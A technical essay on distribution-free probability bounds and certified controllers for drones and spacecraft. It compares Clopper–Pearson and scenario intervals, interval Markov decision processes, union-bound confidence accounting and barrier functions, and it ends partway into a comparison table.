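Badings and colleagues compared their theorem only with Hoeffding's inequality, and their results follow the same pattern. Their intervals were much narrower when nearly all or nearly none of the samples landed inside, and Hoeffding's were slightly narrower for proportions in between. They also simulated an example with a true probability of 0.25, repeating it 100,000 times for each sample size. Their theorem gave better lower bounds, and Hoeffding's inequality gave better upper bounds. Clopper–Pearson does better than both in the table.

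### The extra factor N

The equations of Badings and colleagues are Clopper–Pearson's with β/2 replaced by β/(2N), so their interval is the Clopper–Pearson interval for a risk of β/N. In the example, they calculate a 99.99% interval and report it as a 99% one. The interval is valid but wider than necessary, and Meggendorfer and colleagues prove that it is a weaker version of Clopper–Pearson.

The factor arises because the scenario formula applies when the number of discarded samples is fixed in advance. Here that number depends on N_out, which is known only after sampling. The proof therefore makes the bound hold for all N possible numbers of discarded samples at once. The chance that at least one of N statements is false is at most the sum of their separate chances, so each statement gets only 1/N of the permitted risk.

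Clopper–Pearson does not need to divide the risk this way. The region is fixed, so the number of samples inside it follows a binomial distribution, and the lower bound rises with that number. For p = 0.9 and N = 100, the lower bound is false only when 98 or more samples fall inside, so the method only has to limit the probability of that one event.

In the example, the factor doubles the data needed, because the theorem requires 200 samples, all inside, to reach the lower bound of 0.948 that Clopper–Pearson reaches with 100. The factor matters less when β is tiny, as it must be in a certificate that combines many intervals. With β = 10⁻⁹ and 3,200 samples, all inside, the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.991 and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.993. Such small differences can still add up over a flight of many steps.

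Later papers from the same line of research have switched from scenario intervals to Clopper–Pearson intervals. Nazeri, Badings and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, call the scenario intervals "very loose" and cite the proof by Meggendorfer and colleagues for Clopper–Pearson. They compared the two on a simulated car-parking task with 10,000 noise samples, and Clopper–Pearson gave narrower intervals and higher guaranteed success probabilities. Their controller steers towards a small target area instead of a single point, so the lower bound uses the number of samples that carry the whole area into the region, and the upper bound uses the number that carry any part of it there.

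*Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025), by Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, also uses Clopper–Pearson, but for robots whose equations of motion are unknown, where a recorded transition counts only for the place and control input at which it occurred. The N in the formulas is always the number of transitions used for a single interval. The experiment used 200 million transitions in total, but each interval is computed from only about 1,275 on average.

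For the probability of landing in a region fixed before sampling, Clopper–Pearson gives a narrower interval than the scenario approach from the same counts and is no harder to calculate. The scenario approach is still the right tool when the engineer fits a solution to the samples, as with the barrier functions in a later section.

### Regions without any samples

When no sample lands in a region, the upper bound on the probability of landing there is still positive. For N = 100 and β = 0.01, the bound is 0.094 by the theorem of Badings and colleagues and 0.052 by Clopper–Pearson. For their drone model, however, Badings and colleagues state that they assume this probability is zero.

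Their theorem does not justify this assumption. If a region's true probability is 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 samples land in it. If none do and the region contains an obstacle, the model assigns zero probability to a collision there. If all 100 samples land in the goal region, every other region gets probability zero, so the model assigns success a probability of 1 when the data support a lower bound of only 0.906. More samples reduce the error, but a reviewer should check that the software keeps the positive upper bound for empty regions, as the formula of Nazeri and colleagues does.

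### What "distribution-free" means

All of these bounds are *distribution-free*, meaning that they hold for any noise distribution, provided that it stays fixed and the samples are independent draws from it. Even if the gusts have two typical strengths or far more extremes than a bell curve, each sample lands inside the region with the same chance p, so the number of samples inside follows a binomial distribution. Clopper–Pearson does not need the earlier condition that samples never land exactly on a boundary. The scenario proof uses that condition to ensure that there is always a single outermost sample.

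The Clopper–Pearson bound is guaranteed only if the samples are independent. Suppose that all 3,200 readings in the previous section's correlated log, which carry about as much information as 240 independent ones, land inside a region. If the engineer enters N = 3,200 with β = 0.01, the lower bound on the probability of landing in that region is 0.998, but 240 independent readings would support only 0.978.

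Clopper–Pearson also requires that the region not depend on the samples. Suppose an engineer draws the smallest range that contains 100 recorded gusts, then treats that range as if it had been fixed beforehand. The one-sided calculation at 99% confidence would give a lower bound of 0.955. The correct figure is 0.935, from the scenario formula with d = 2, because the samples determined both ends of the range.

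Without assuming a shape for the distribution, we also cannot extrapolate to rare events. A Gaussian curve fitted to 100 gusts can give a probability for a gust that occurs once in a million steps, but that number depends on the assumed curve. Without the curve, if 100 sampled gusts all stay below a limit fixed in advance, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 3% of gusts exceed it.

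## Computing a controller with a guaranteed chance of success

A mission is a chain of steps, and at each step the controller can choose among several manoeuvres. The intervals in the previous section bound the probabilities of a single step's outcomes. To bound the chance of success for the whole mission, Badings and colleagues build an *interval Markov decision process* (interval MDP), a finite model of states and actions in which each transition probability is an interval instead of a single number. A computer then searches this model for the actions with the highest guaranteed chance of reaching the goal. Badings and colleagues introduced the method in their 2021 paper on sampling-based control and extended it in 2023.

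### Cells and target points

The engineer first divides a bounded part of the state space into cells. For the drone model with one position and one velocity, a cell might cover positions from −1 to 1 m and velocities from 1 to 3 m/s. Each cell becomes one state of the finite model. One extra state stands for everything outside the grid, and entering it counts as failure. The edges of the goal and unsafe regions must line up with cell edges, so no cell is partly safe and partly unsafe.

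The actions are target points, one at the centre of each cell. Choosing an action means steering so that the drone would arrive exactly at that point if there were no noise. Because the method merges every two time steps of the drone model, it chooses two inputs, u₁ and u₂, together. In still air the example drone then moves as follows:

p(k+2) = p(k) + 2v(k) + 1.5u₁ + 0.5u₂

v(k+2) = v(k) + u₁ + u₂

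For the target point (4 m, 2 m/s), solving these two equations gives

u₁ = 3 − p − 1.5v

u₂ = −1 + p + 0.5v

A drone at 0 m with velocity 2 m/s needs no input, because it will glide to the target. A drone at −0.5 m with velocity 1.5 m/s needs inputs of 1.25 m/s² and then −0.75 m/s². Both arrive at the same point with the same velocity.

An action is available in a cell only if the drone can reach the target from every state in the cell with inputs between −4 and 4 m/s². The formulas are linear, so it is enough to check the corners. For the target (4 m, 2 m/s), no corner of the example cell needs an input larger than 2.5 m/s² in either direction, so the action is available. For the target (6 m, 2 m/s), the first input is 5 − p − 1.5v. This is 2 m/s² from the centre of the cell but 4.5 m/s² from the corner at −1 m and 1 m/s. The rotors can't supply that much, so the action is unavailable in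 the whole cell. If the engineer cuts the cell in half at 0 m, the front half needs at most 3.5 m/s², and the action becomes available there. This is why a finer grid gives the controller more choices.

### Why the starting point drops out

With noise, the drone lands at the target point plus the noise of the merged step. If that noise is (−0.4 m, −0.8 m/s), both drones in the example end at 3.6 m with velocity 1.2 m/s. Their starting states don't affect the result because the inputs compensate for them. The probability of landing in a given cell is therefore exactly the same for every starting state in which the action is available.

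This lets the engineer shift the same N noise samples to every target point and turn the count in each cell into an interval, as in the previous section.

Badings, Romao and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Stability-Based Abstraction Framework for Reach-Avoid Control of Stochastic Dynamical Systems* that most other grid methods instead tie an action to a fixed control input. With zero input and in still air, drones starting in the example cell would arrive anywhere between 1 and 7 m. No single probability describes them all, so the calculation has to allow for an error at every step. An error of one percentage point per step could add up to 32 points after 32 steps, and over an unlimited horizon the bound would become useless.

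Steering to a fixed point removes this error, so the method of Badings and colleagues also works for missions without a time limit. In their test on a room-heating problem with 383 states, solving the model took 1.7 seconds for a four-step horizon and 3.4 seconds for an unlimited one.

The statistical uncertainty still compounds along a route. Suppose a route has ten legs, each with a true success probability of 0.995 and a lower bound of 0.99. The drone completes the route with probability 0.951, but the guaranteed probability is only 0.904. More samples narrow this gap, but reducing discretisation error requires a finer grid.

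### Finding the best worst case

The computer uses *robust value iteration*, which works backwards from the end of the mission. With no steps left, the guaranteed success probability is 1 in a goal cell and 0 everywhere else. With one step left, the computer finds the lowest success probability that the intervals allow for each action available in a cell, and keeps the action for which this number is highest. It repeats this for two steps left, using the values it has just calculated, and so on back to the start.

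Suppose a drone can reach its goal through a short gap or by a longer route with two legs. If it takes the gap, it reaches the goal with a probability between 0.84 and 0.94. Each leg of the longer route succeeds with a probability between 0.92 and 0.98. Any failure on either route is a crash.

| Route | Worst case | Best case |
|---|---|---|
| Short gap | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Longer route | 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846 | 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.960 |

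The computer chooses the longer route because its worst-case chance of success is 0.846, compared with 0.84 for the gap. This may be the wrong choice. If the true probabilities are 0.89 for the gap and 0.94 for each leg of the longer route, the longer route succeeds with probability 0.884, slightly less than the gap. The guarantee of 0.846 still holds for the longer route. With more samples, the intervals might shrink to 0.87–0.91 for the gap and 0.93–0.96 for each leg. The worst cases would then be 0.87 for the gap and 0.865 for the longer route, so the computer would switch to the gap.

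Most actions have more than two possible outcomes, and the worst case must respect the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Badings, Gracia and colleagues (2026), in *DARSY*, a paper on a software tool of that name, describe the standard way to find it. Each outcome first receives its lower bound. The computer then hands out the remaining probability, starting with the worst outcome and filling each one up to its upper bound. Here is an example with three outcomes:

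| Outcome | Guaranteed success from there | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 0 | 0.02–0.10 | 0.10 |
| Off course, but recoverable | 0.5 | 0.15–0.35 | 0.30 |
| Goal | 1 | 0.60–0.80 | 0.60 |

The lower bounds add up to 0.77, which leaves 0.23 to assign. In the worst case, 0.08 goes to the obstacle, which brings it to its upper bound, and the other 0.15 goes to the recoverable cell, raising its probability to 0.30. The worst-case success probability is therefore 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.75. Using the lower bounds alone would give 0.675, which is too pessimistic because the probabilities of where the drone ends up must add up to 1.

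### Fetching more samples and flying

The computer also calculates the best success probability that the intervals allow. Comparing both results with the required probability η leads to one of three decisions in the 2023 version of the method:

- If the worst-case result is at least η, the engineer has a certified controller.
- If even the best-case result is below η, the procedure stops, because more samples would not help.
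- If η lies between the two, the engineer collects more samples (twice as many in the drone benchmark) and recalculates the intervals. The cells and actions stay the same.

Stopping in the second case means that no controller built on this grid is likely to be good enough. A finer grid with more actions might still succeed.

In flight, the controller finds the cell that contains the current state, looks up the action for that cell and step number in a table, and calculates the inputs from the formulas above. These steps are quick because all the heavy computation happens on the ground. If a gust blows the drone off the grid, the table has no entry for its state. An engineer can add a backup controller for that case without weakening the guarantee, which already counts leaving the grid as a failure.

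### The drone benchmark

Badings and colleagues looked for a controller with a guaranteed success probability of at least 0.75 in the drone benchmark, which has 25,515 cells and 32 merged steps. They started with 25 noise samples and repeatedly doubled the number until it reached 12,800. For each sample size, they simulated 10,000 flights with the resulting controller, enough to measure its success rate to within about one percentage point. They repeated the experiment ten times.

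Under strong turbulence, the guaranteed probability reached 0.75 with 3,200 samples. The simulated success rate stayed above the guarantee at every sample size. Building and solving the model with 3,200 samples took about five and a half minutes on a 32-core computer.

For comparison, they built an ordinary Markov decision process with the same cells and actions, treating the fraction of samples that landed in each cell as the true probability. This model predicted much higher success rates than its controllers achieved in simulation. This is probably partly because the computer picks the action with the highest estimate, and so tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high. An action that fails 10% of the time has a 7% chance of showing no failures in 25 samples. The drone has about 48 available actions per cell. If 48 such actions had independent estimates, there would be a 97% chance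 that at least one of them showed no failures. The actions share their noise samples, so the real effect is smaller, but the search repeats this selection at every step. If intervals are used instead and all of them contain the true probabilities, the worst case for the chosen action is a valid bound even though the action was selected for looking best.

Two details weaken the drone result. The interval risk of 0.01 applies to each interval separately, and a later section gives the resulting confidence for the whole model. The result also depends on the drone never ending up in a cell that received no samples, an assumption questioned in the previous section.

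A rough calculation shows how much that assumption matters. With 3,200 samples, each action in the drone model leads to about 19 cells on average. Suppose the samples for one action fall evenly into 20 safe cells. The theorem gives each of these cells a lower bound of about 0.034, or 0.68 in total. If every other cell has probability zero, the remaining 0.32 must also go to the 20 safe cells, and the action looks perfectly safe. But the theorem's upper bound for an empty cell is about 0.004, so the 0.32 could instead be spread over 77 unsafe cells. The worst case would then be a 32% chance of a crash in one step, and no drone controller could reach 0.75 under this calculation. The simulations suggest that the certified figure is true in the simulated wind, but the theorem alone does not establish it.

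### Satellite and spacecraft docking

In the satellite benchmark, one satellite must dock with another within 16 steps while avoiding a third between them. The model has six state variables, like the drone's, but a finer grid of 158,125 cells. With 3,200 samples, the guaranteed chance of success was 0.56, while the controller succeeded in 74% of simulated runs.

A smaller docking problem from SReachTools, a software package for computing safe controllers, shows how this gap depends on the number of samples. It has four state variables, 3,200 cells and eight time steps. Badings and colleagues also ran it with ten times the noise variance.

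| Samples | Certified, normal noise | Simulated, normal noise | Certified, strong noise | Simulated, strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| 400 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 1,600 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The spacecraft docked almost equally well at every sample size, so the extra data mainly improved the guarantee the engineer could prove. With 25 samples and normal noise, a controller that practically never failed had a certified success probability of only 0.44.

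The strong-noise columns also show that more data stops being useful at 1,600 samples, where the certificate is within three percentage points of the simulated success rate.

Badings and colleagues compared these results with two sampling methods from SReachTools, which plan the whole sequence of inputs in advance and do not react to the noise. Under normal noise, the particle method computed a success probability of 0.88 but achieved 0.83 in simulation. Under strong noise, it computed 0.40 and achieved 0.19. The method has no confidence guarantee, so these results do not contradict any theorem. The Voronoi method, which does have a confidence guarantee, computed 0.85 and achieved 0.86 under normal noise but found no solution under strong noise. Both methods were faster, taking 0.7 and 3.5 seconds under normal noise, compared with 7 to 17 seconds for the interval MDP.

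All of these results come from simulations. In both docking problems the noise is Gaussian, although the algorithm does not use this fact. The simulator uses the same equations of motion and the same independence assumption as the certificate, so a simulated success rate above the certified one shows only that the certified rate is conservative when those assumptions hold. The simulations provide no evidence about a drone whose mass differs from the model's, or about gusts that last over several time steps.

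### Where the caution comes from

Steering to fixed points removes the discretisation error, so for a given controller, the finite model with the true probabilities would have exactly the same success probability as the robot. The gap between certified and simulated success must therefore come from the probability intervals and any later simplification of the model.

The intervals are wide when N is small, which lowers the guaranteed chance of success. Robust value iteration lowers it further by choosing the worst case separately for each cell, action and step. The worst case may be that most gusts come from the left in one cell and from the right in the next. These cannot both be true, because there is only one noise distribution, but the calculation allows the combination. Ruling it out would link the probabilities of different cells, and the backward calculation could no longer treat the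 cells one at a time.

A coarse grid makes the controller itself worse because it removes actions, as in the example with the target at 6 m. This lowers both the certified and the simulated success rate, so a reviewer who looks only at the gap between them will not notice the loss.

With many samples, a method that doesn't know the noise distribution can give guarantees close to those of a method that does. On a room-heating problem, Badings and colleagues compared their bounds from 12,800 samples with those of StocHy, a tool that needs the exact distribution. Their guarantees were slightly higher than StocHy's near the target temperature and slightly lower near the edge of the grid. StocHy took 45 minutes to build its model, while their method took seconds.

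### The size of the grid

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables. In a six-dimensional grid, halving the cell width along every dimension produces 64 times as many cells. A fuller drone model that adds three tilt angles and three rates of rotation has twelve state variables, and dividing each into only five intervals would produce 244 million cells.

The number of transitions grows even faster. In the worst case, it is proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of cells, because each transition has a starting cell, an action and a landing cell. The satellite model had 339 million transitions with 3,200 samples. With 20,000 samples it had 560 million, since more samples reach more cells, and the computer ran out of its 64 GB of memory.

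To get around this limit, the 2023 paper merges landing cells with similar guaranteed success probabilities. For example, all cells with a guarantee between 0.70 and 0.71 become one state, and the calculation treats every cell in the group as the worst one. The groups change at each step, so the computer builds a new, smaller model each time. In the satellite problem with 3,200 samples, the largest reported model had 52 million transitions. The total running time rose by about 20%, but the computer could also solve the problem with 20,000 samples, which it couldn't before.

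With groups one percentage point wide, merging can lower the guarantee by at most one point per step. The paper calls this width typical. If the satellite calculation used it, merging would account for at most 8 of the 18 points between 0.56 and 0.74, because the calculation has eight merged steps, and the intervals would account for the rest. The scheme works only for missions with a time limit.

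### Linear motion and full control

The method requires linear equations of motion. If the equations are nonlinear, the set of states that can reach a target point may have a complicated shape, which can make it hard to check whether a whole cell lies inside that set.

It also requires *full actuation*, meaning that the inputs can set every state variable. Merging steps achieves this for the drone but has two drawbacks. The controller fixes both inputs at the start of a merged step, so it cannot correct for the first gust until after the second. The finite model also checks for collisions only at the end of a merged step. In the earlier example, a drone gliding from 0 to 4 m passes 2 m halfway through, so the model would miss a collision with an obstacle between 1.5 and 2.5 m. An engineer can reduce this risk by enlarging the obstacles on the grid or by removing actions whose paths pass close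 to one.

### Later grids

Several later papers reduce the computation required. In April 2024, Badings and colleagues proposed stabilising the robot first. A standard feedback controller continuously pulls it towards a chosen state, and the finite model is used only to choose a small correction to that controller's input. Limiting the correction means that fewer targets can be reached from each cell, so the model has fewer transitions. In a test with two state variables, this cut the number of transitions from 39.8 million to 15.8 million and hardly weakened the guarantee. A tighter limit cut it to 4.0 million but weakened the guarantee considerably.

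The result depends on where the feedback controller pulls the robot. In one spacecraft docking problem, it pulled towards the goal, and the model shrank from 1.6 million transitions to 280,000 while the guarantee fell from 0.80 to 0.79. In another, it pulled the spacecraft into the unsafe region, and the guarantee fell from 0.86 to 0.0072 because the small corrections that remained were too weak to steer the spacecraft away. Engineers should compare the two guarantees on a coarse grid before relying on the smaller model.

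In January 2025, Nazeri and colleagues extended the approach to nonlinear motion. They run simulations forwards from many states to find a set from which the robot can certainly reach a target area. The set may be too small, which leaves the controller with fewer actions, but it never includes an action the robot cannot carry out.

The DARSY tool of November 2026 returns to fixed control inputs, so it needs neither full actuation nor linear motion. It also doesn't need the equations of motion, as a later section explains. The drawback is that each sample shows only where the robot goes from one starting state. To cover the other states in the cell, the tool adds a margin around the observed landing point, and this margin may overlap several cells. Using smaller cells shrinks the margin, but collecting more samples does not.

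Badings and colleagues reduce the resulting loss by adding a second layer of intervals for blocks of neighbouring cells. Suppose that 100 samples all land near the border between two safe cells, and every margin overlaps both. No sample can be assigned to one cell with certainty, so the lower bound for each cell is zero, and the worst case can place much of the probability outside both cells. But every sample certainly lies in the block formed by the two cells. With an interval risk of 0.01, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound for the block is 0.948, so even the worst case must place at least that much probability in the block.

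DARSY also solves the problem of empty cells. It uses a small first batch of samples to draw a box around the places where the robot tends to land. It then uses an independent second batch to compute a probability interval for each cell in the box and one for landing anywhere outside it, which counts as failure. The guarantee remains valid because the second batch played no part in choosing the box. If none of 3,200 samples in the second batch falls outside the box, an interval risk of 0.01 gives an upper bound of 0.0017 on the probability of landing outside. In the rough calculation for the drone, the cells outside could be assigned a probability of 0.32.

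Other extensions allow different kinds of missions. DARSY handles tasks such as visiting one location and then another by adding a memory of completed stages to each cell. This memory multiplies the number of states, so a mission with four stages can need about four times as many as a single flight to a goal. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) connects interval MDPs built from noise samples with a broader theory of such requirements.

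## Checking that the stated confidence covers the whole calculation

The proof for an interval MDP requires every probability interval in the model to contain the true probability. If each interval has a 1% risk of being wrong, a model with a million intervals may contain around ten thousand wrong ones. To state an overall confidence, an engineer must count the intervals and make the risk for each one small enough that all of them are probably right.

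### Adding up the risks

According to the *union bound*, also called Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. If a model has m intervals, each with interval risk β, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most

α = β × m

The events need not be independent. In the method of Badings and colleagues, all the intervals come from the same N noise samples, so one unlucky set of samples can make thousands of them wrong together. The sum is still an upper bound on the risk, though it then overstates it.

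Only distinct intervals count. The chance of landing in a cell depends on the target point and not on the starting cell, so there is at most one distinct interval for each pair of an action and a landing cell. This gives the paper's general formula:

α = β × (number of actions) × (number of states)

A uniform grid has fewer distinct intervals, because only the position of the landing cell relative to the target matters. On a line of five cells with a target at the centre of each, the landing cell can lie anywhere from four cells to the left of the target to four cells to the right. That makes nine distinct intervals instead of 25. For a grid with r₁, r₂, …, r_n cells along its n dimensions, the formula becomes

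α = β × [(2r₁ − 1)(2r₂ − 1)…(2r_n − 1) + number of actions]

The last term covers the chance of leaving the grid, which differs from target to target.

### The satellite and the drone

The satellite's grid has 11 × 23 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 158,125 cells, with one action per cell. The grid formula gives

21 × 45 × 9⁴ + 158,125 = 6,358,270 intervals

An overall confidence of 95% allows α = 0.05, so β must be 0.05/6,358,270, or 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. Badings and colleagues used this value.

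The satellite's certified success probability of 0.56 comes from the version of the calculation that merges landing cells with similar guarantees. For this version, the paper multiplies β by the number of groups, steps and actions. With 100 groups, which the paper calls typical, and eight merged steps, α would be 0.995, leaving almost no confidence. This formula is more pessimistic than necessary, because the interval for a group is the sum of the intervals for its cells. If all the original intervals are right, so are the sums, and α stays at 0.05. This argument would not work for a program that counted the samples in each group and calculated a new interval, because the samples determine the groups.

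In the drone benchmark, β is 0.01. The table applies both formulas to both benchmarks. The drone's grid figures are ranges that cover every uniform grid of 25,515 cells with more than one cell along each of the six dimensions.

| | Satellite | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Interval risk β in the paper | 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01 |
| Intervals, general formula | 25.0 billion | 651 million |
| Intervals, grid formula | 6.36 million | 0.68 to 0.87 million |
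| Bound on α, general formula | 197 | 6.5 million |
| Bound on α, grid formula | 0.05 | 6,800 to 8,700 |
| β for 95% confidence, general formula | 2.0 × 10⁻¹² | 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| β for 95% confidence, grid formula | 7.86 × 10⁻⁹ | about 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

An upper bound on a probability is useless if it exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no overall confidence for the drone under either formula. The paper warns that large models need a β much closer to zero. Its two-room heating benchmark, with 35,721 cells and the same β, has the same problem.

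None of this shows that the drone's certified success rates are wrong, and the simulated rates stayed above them at every sample size. Each interval's risk of error is also much lower than the stated 1%, because it is a Clopper–Pearson interval calculated for a risk of β/N, which is 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ for 3,200 samples. With this smaller risk, the grid formula bounds α by 2.1 to 2.7, which is still above 1 and so too high to guarantee any overall confidence. With 12,800 samples, the bound falls to between 0.53 and 0.68, and the higher value gives an overall confidence of about 32%.

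To reach 95% with the general formula, the drone needs a β of about 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹, which is 130 million times smaller than 0.01. This widens the intervals only modestly, because their width grows with the square root of the logarithm of 1/β. With 3,200 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.061 on each side of the estimate, up from about 0.029.

That is still a noticeable loss for the drone, whose samples spread over about 19 cells per action. Under the theorem of Badings and colleagues, a cell that receives 160 of the 3,200 samples has a lower bound of 0.034 at β = 0.01 and 0.026 at the smaller β. With about 9,000 samples, and the same 5% of them in the cell, the lower bound at the smaller β would rise back to 0.034. The benchmark went up to 12,800 samples, so it could probably have certified a success probability of 0.75 at 95% confidence if the choice of β were the only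 problem.

### Intervals selected by the samples

Most of the drone's 651 million possible intervals belong to cells that no sample reached. With 3,200 samples, only about 490,000 pairs of an action and a landing cell have any samples. Dividing α by this smaller number is not valid, because the number is determined by the samples. *Temporal Logic Control for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems Under Unknown Disturbances* (2024) points out that the union bound needs a number of intervals that does not depend on the samples. Its method fixes an estimate of that number in advance and then checks that the actual number does not exceed it.

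Limiting the number of intervals the model uses may not be enough if the samples also influence which ones it uses. Suppose there are 1,000 candidate intervals, each with an independent 0.1% risk of being wrong, and the model uses only one. If the engineer picks the interval before sampling, the risk is 0.1%. But there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 1,000 is wrong, and a selection rule that favours optimistic intervals may well pick a wrong one.

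Nazeri and colleagues' method for robots with unknown equations of motion involves a selection of this kind. In their car-parking experiment, they divide each of 144 cells into nine pieces. For each piece, the algorithm calculates intervals for 121 control inputs and, for each target cell, keeps the input that looks most likely to reach it. The finished model has 8,199 transitions, so they set the risk for each interval at 0.05/10,000 and state an overall confidence of 95%.

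This count leaves out the intervals for the rejected inputs, although the algorithm compared all the inputs. Counting every piece, input and landing cell gives 1,296 × 121 × 144, or about 22.6 million intervals. At a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁶ each, the bound on α is 113, so the published 95% needs either a further argument or a smaller β. A β of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ would be enough. At the average of 1,275 transitions per interval, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.090 for this β, up from 0.071. The engineer could use a larger β if landing cells that the car cannot reach were ruled out before sampling.

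The other solution is to select with one set of data and calculate the intervals with another, as the DARSY tool does with its two batches of samples. This fixes the number of intervals before the second batch, and Badings and colleagues divide α by that number, which includes the intervals for blocks of cells.

### Cells that no sample reached

The assumption of Badings and colleagues that cells without samples have probability zero also affects the overall confidence. Under their theorem, the upper bound for such a cell is the solution of

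(1 − p_high)^N = β/(2N)

For N = 3,200 and β = 0.01, p_high is about 0.42%. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) restates the theorem with the same upper bound.

Replacing this bound with zero breaks the proof. The union bound requires each interval to have at most a β chance of missing the true probability. A cell with a true probability of 0.1% has a 4% chance of receiving none of the 3,200 samples, which makes the interval from 0 to 0 wrong. For a cell with a true probability of 0.01%, the chance is 73%. If the noise can carry the drone to any cell, however rarely, at least one of these zero intervals is almost certainly wrong. Choosing a smaller β doesn't help, because the zero does not depend on β. The satellite result has the same gap, so its 95% confidence does not follow from the theorem, even though β is calculated correctly.

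The zeros follow from how the paper defines an interval MDP, which allows a lower bound of zero only if the upper bound is also zero. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) explains that without such a rule, an interval can contain both zero and positive values. The worst case can then add or remove a transition, which complicates the search for a controller in some temporal-logic tasks. But robust value iteration can handle these intervals directly when computing the probability of reaching a goal, so the drone calculation could have kept the positive upper bounds.

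*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) does keep every upper bound on a transition probability above zero, because a transition that never occurs in finite data may still be possible. The drawback is that the guarantee becomes trivial for some tasks that never end. For example, if a drone must patrol forever and the worst case allows a small chance of a crash at every step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is zero.

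Giving each empty cell its own upper bound makes the proof valid again, but the rough calculation in the previous section showed that this could put a lot of probability in unsafe cells. DARSY puts much less there because it uses a single interval for landing anywhere outside the selected cells. Suppose a first batch selects 20 landing cells for each of the drone's actions. Adding the interval for everywhere else gives 21 × 25,515 = 535,815 intervals, so 95% confidence requires a β of 9.3 × 10⁻⁸. If none of 3,200 new samples lands outside the selected cells, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on landing there is 0.53% per step. Over 32 merged steps, this could lower the certified success probability by up to 16 percentage points. With 12,800 new samples, the loss would be at most about 4 points.

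### Sampling until the bound passes

An engineer who may repeat a failed test has more than one chance to obtain a false certificate. For example, 59 trials without a failure support the claim, with 95% confidence, that a drone fails at most 5% of the time. A drone that fails slightly more than 5% of the time has nearly a 5% chance of passing all 59 trials. If the engineer runs up to ten separate batches of 59 trials and reports the first clean one, the chance of a false claim rises to about 39%.

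The algorithm of Badings and colleagues has a similar loop, which draws a larger set of samples whenever the result is inconclusive, for up to ten rounds in the drone benchmark. Their theorem covers a single model built from a fixed number of samples, and neither the theorem nor the algorithm divides α among the rounds. If α = 0.05 in each of ten rounds, the union bound guarantees only that the chance of at least one false bound is no more than 50%. The actual chance may be much lower, especially if later rounds reuse earlier samples, but the proof does not establish 95% confidence for the whole run.

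Dividing α by ten solves the problem and widens the margin only slightly. For the drone, β falls from 7.7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 7.7 × 10⁻¹², and the Hoeffding margin with 3,200 samples grows from 0.061 to 0.064. If the number of rounds has no limit, the engineer can allow α/2 for the first round, α/4 for the second and so on, because these amounts never add up to more than α.

Alternatively, the engineer can use the early rounds only to decide how many samples to collect, then issue the certificate from a single calculation on a new set of that size. That calculation can use all of α, provided the engineer accepts the result without trying again. In their paper on nonlinear motion, Nazeri and colleagues avoid the question by building each model from a fixed number of noise samples.

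### Using the same data twice

Reusing data does not invalidate the stated confidence when the union bound already covers every way of using the data. The engineer can therefore shift the same 3,200 noise samples to each of the drone's 25,515 target points, and the computer can use the resulting intervals to choose the best controller, however many it compares.

The stated confidence may not hold if a controller is tested on the same data used to select it. Suppose an engineer has 50 candidate controllers, each of which fails on 6% of missions, and simulates 59 missions with each. Any one controller has only a 2.6% chance of finishing with no failures, but if the results are independent across controllers, there is a 73% chance that at least one of the 50 does. If the engineer picks that one and claims with 95% confidence that it fails on at most 5% of missions, the claim is false, because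 its failure rate is still 6%.

To fix this, the engineer can either test the selected controller on 59 new missions or divide α by the number of candidates. With 50 candidates, α becomes 0.05/50 = 0.001. A controller must then complete 135 missions without a failure instead of 59, but the claim holds whichever controller the engineer picks.

The same applies to the grid. If an engineer tries five grids on one set of samples and reports the best guarantee, α must cover the intervals of all five grids. Moving the cell borders after looking at the samples is worse, because the number of grids the engineer might have drawn has no obvious limit.

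### A checklist for reviewers

- Multiply β by the number of intervals the method could have calculated, including those for rejected inputs. If the result exceeds the stated α, ask for a further argument, and if it is 1 or more, the union bound gives no confidence at all.
- Ask whether that number was fixed before sampling. A count of the transitions in the finished model usually was not.
- Look up a cell without samples in the software's output. Its upper bound should be positive, unless a separate interval covers all such cells together.
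- Ask how many rounds of sampling took place, and how many other grids or settings the engineer tried and abandoned.
- Find out which data selected the controller. If the success bound comes from test runs, they should be new, or α should cover all the candidates.

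## Using barrier functions instead of a grid

A *barrier function* removes the need for the grid and its many probability intervals. It assigns a number to every state, and an engineer proves that the robot stays in a safe set by showing how this number changes from one step to the next. The number of noise samples needed then depends mainly on how many adjustable parameters the function has.

### A drone between two walls

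Suppose a hovering drone drifts along a line between two walls, each 1 m from the midpoint. At each step, a gust shifts the drone by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation 0.1 m, and nothing corrects the drift. The drone starts within 0.25 m of the midpoint and must avoid both walls for 10 steps.

Let x be the drone's offset from the midpoint, and let h(x) = x², which is at least 1 once the drone has reached a wall. After a gust w, the new value is (x + w)², which averages x² + 0.01 because w averages zero and w² averages 0.01. So h grows by 0.01 per step on average. It starts at 0.0625 or less, so if we stop the drone at the first wall it hits, the average of h after 10 steps is at most 0.0625 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.1625. Since h is at least 1 on every flight that hits a wall and never negative on the others, at most 16.25% of flights can hit a wall. The drone therefore stays clear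 of the walls with probability at least 0.8375.

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2023) compares barrier functions with grids, using the same numbers and Gaussian noise of known spread. The true probability in its example is 0.9884.

| Method | Guaranteed probability |
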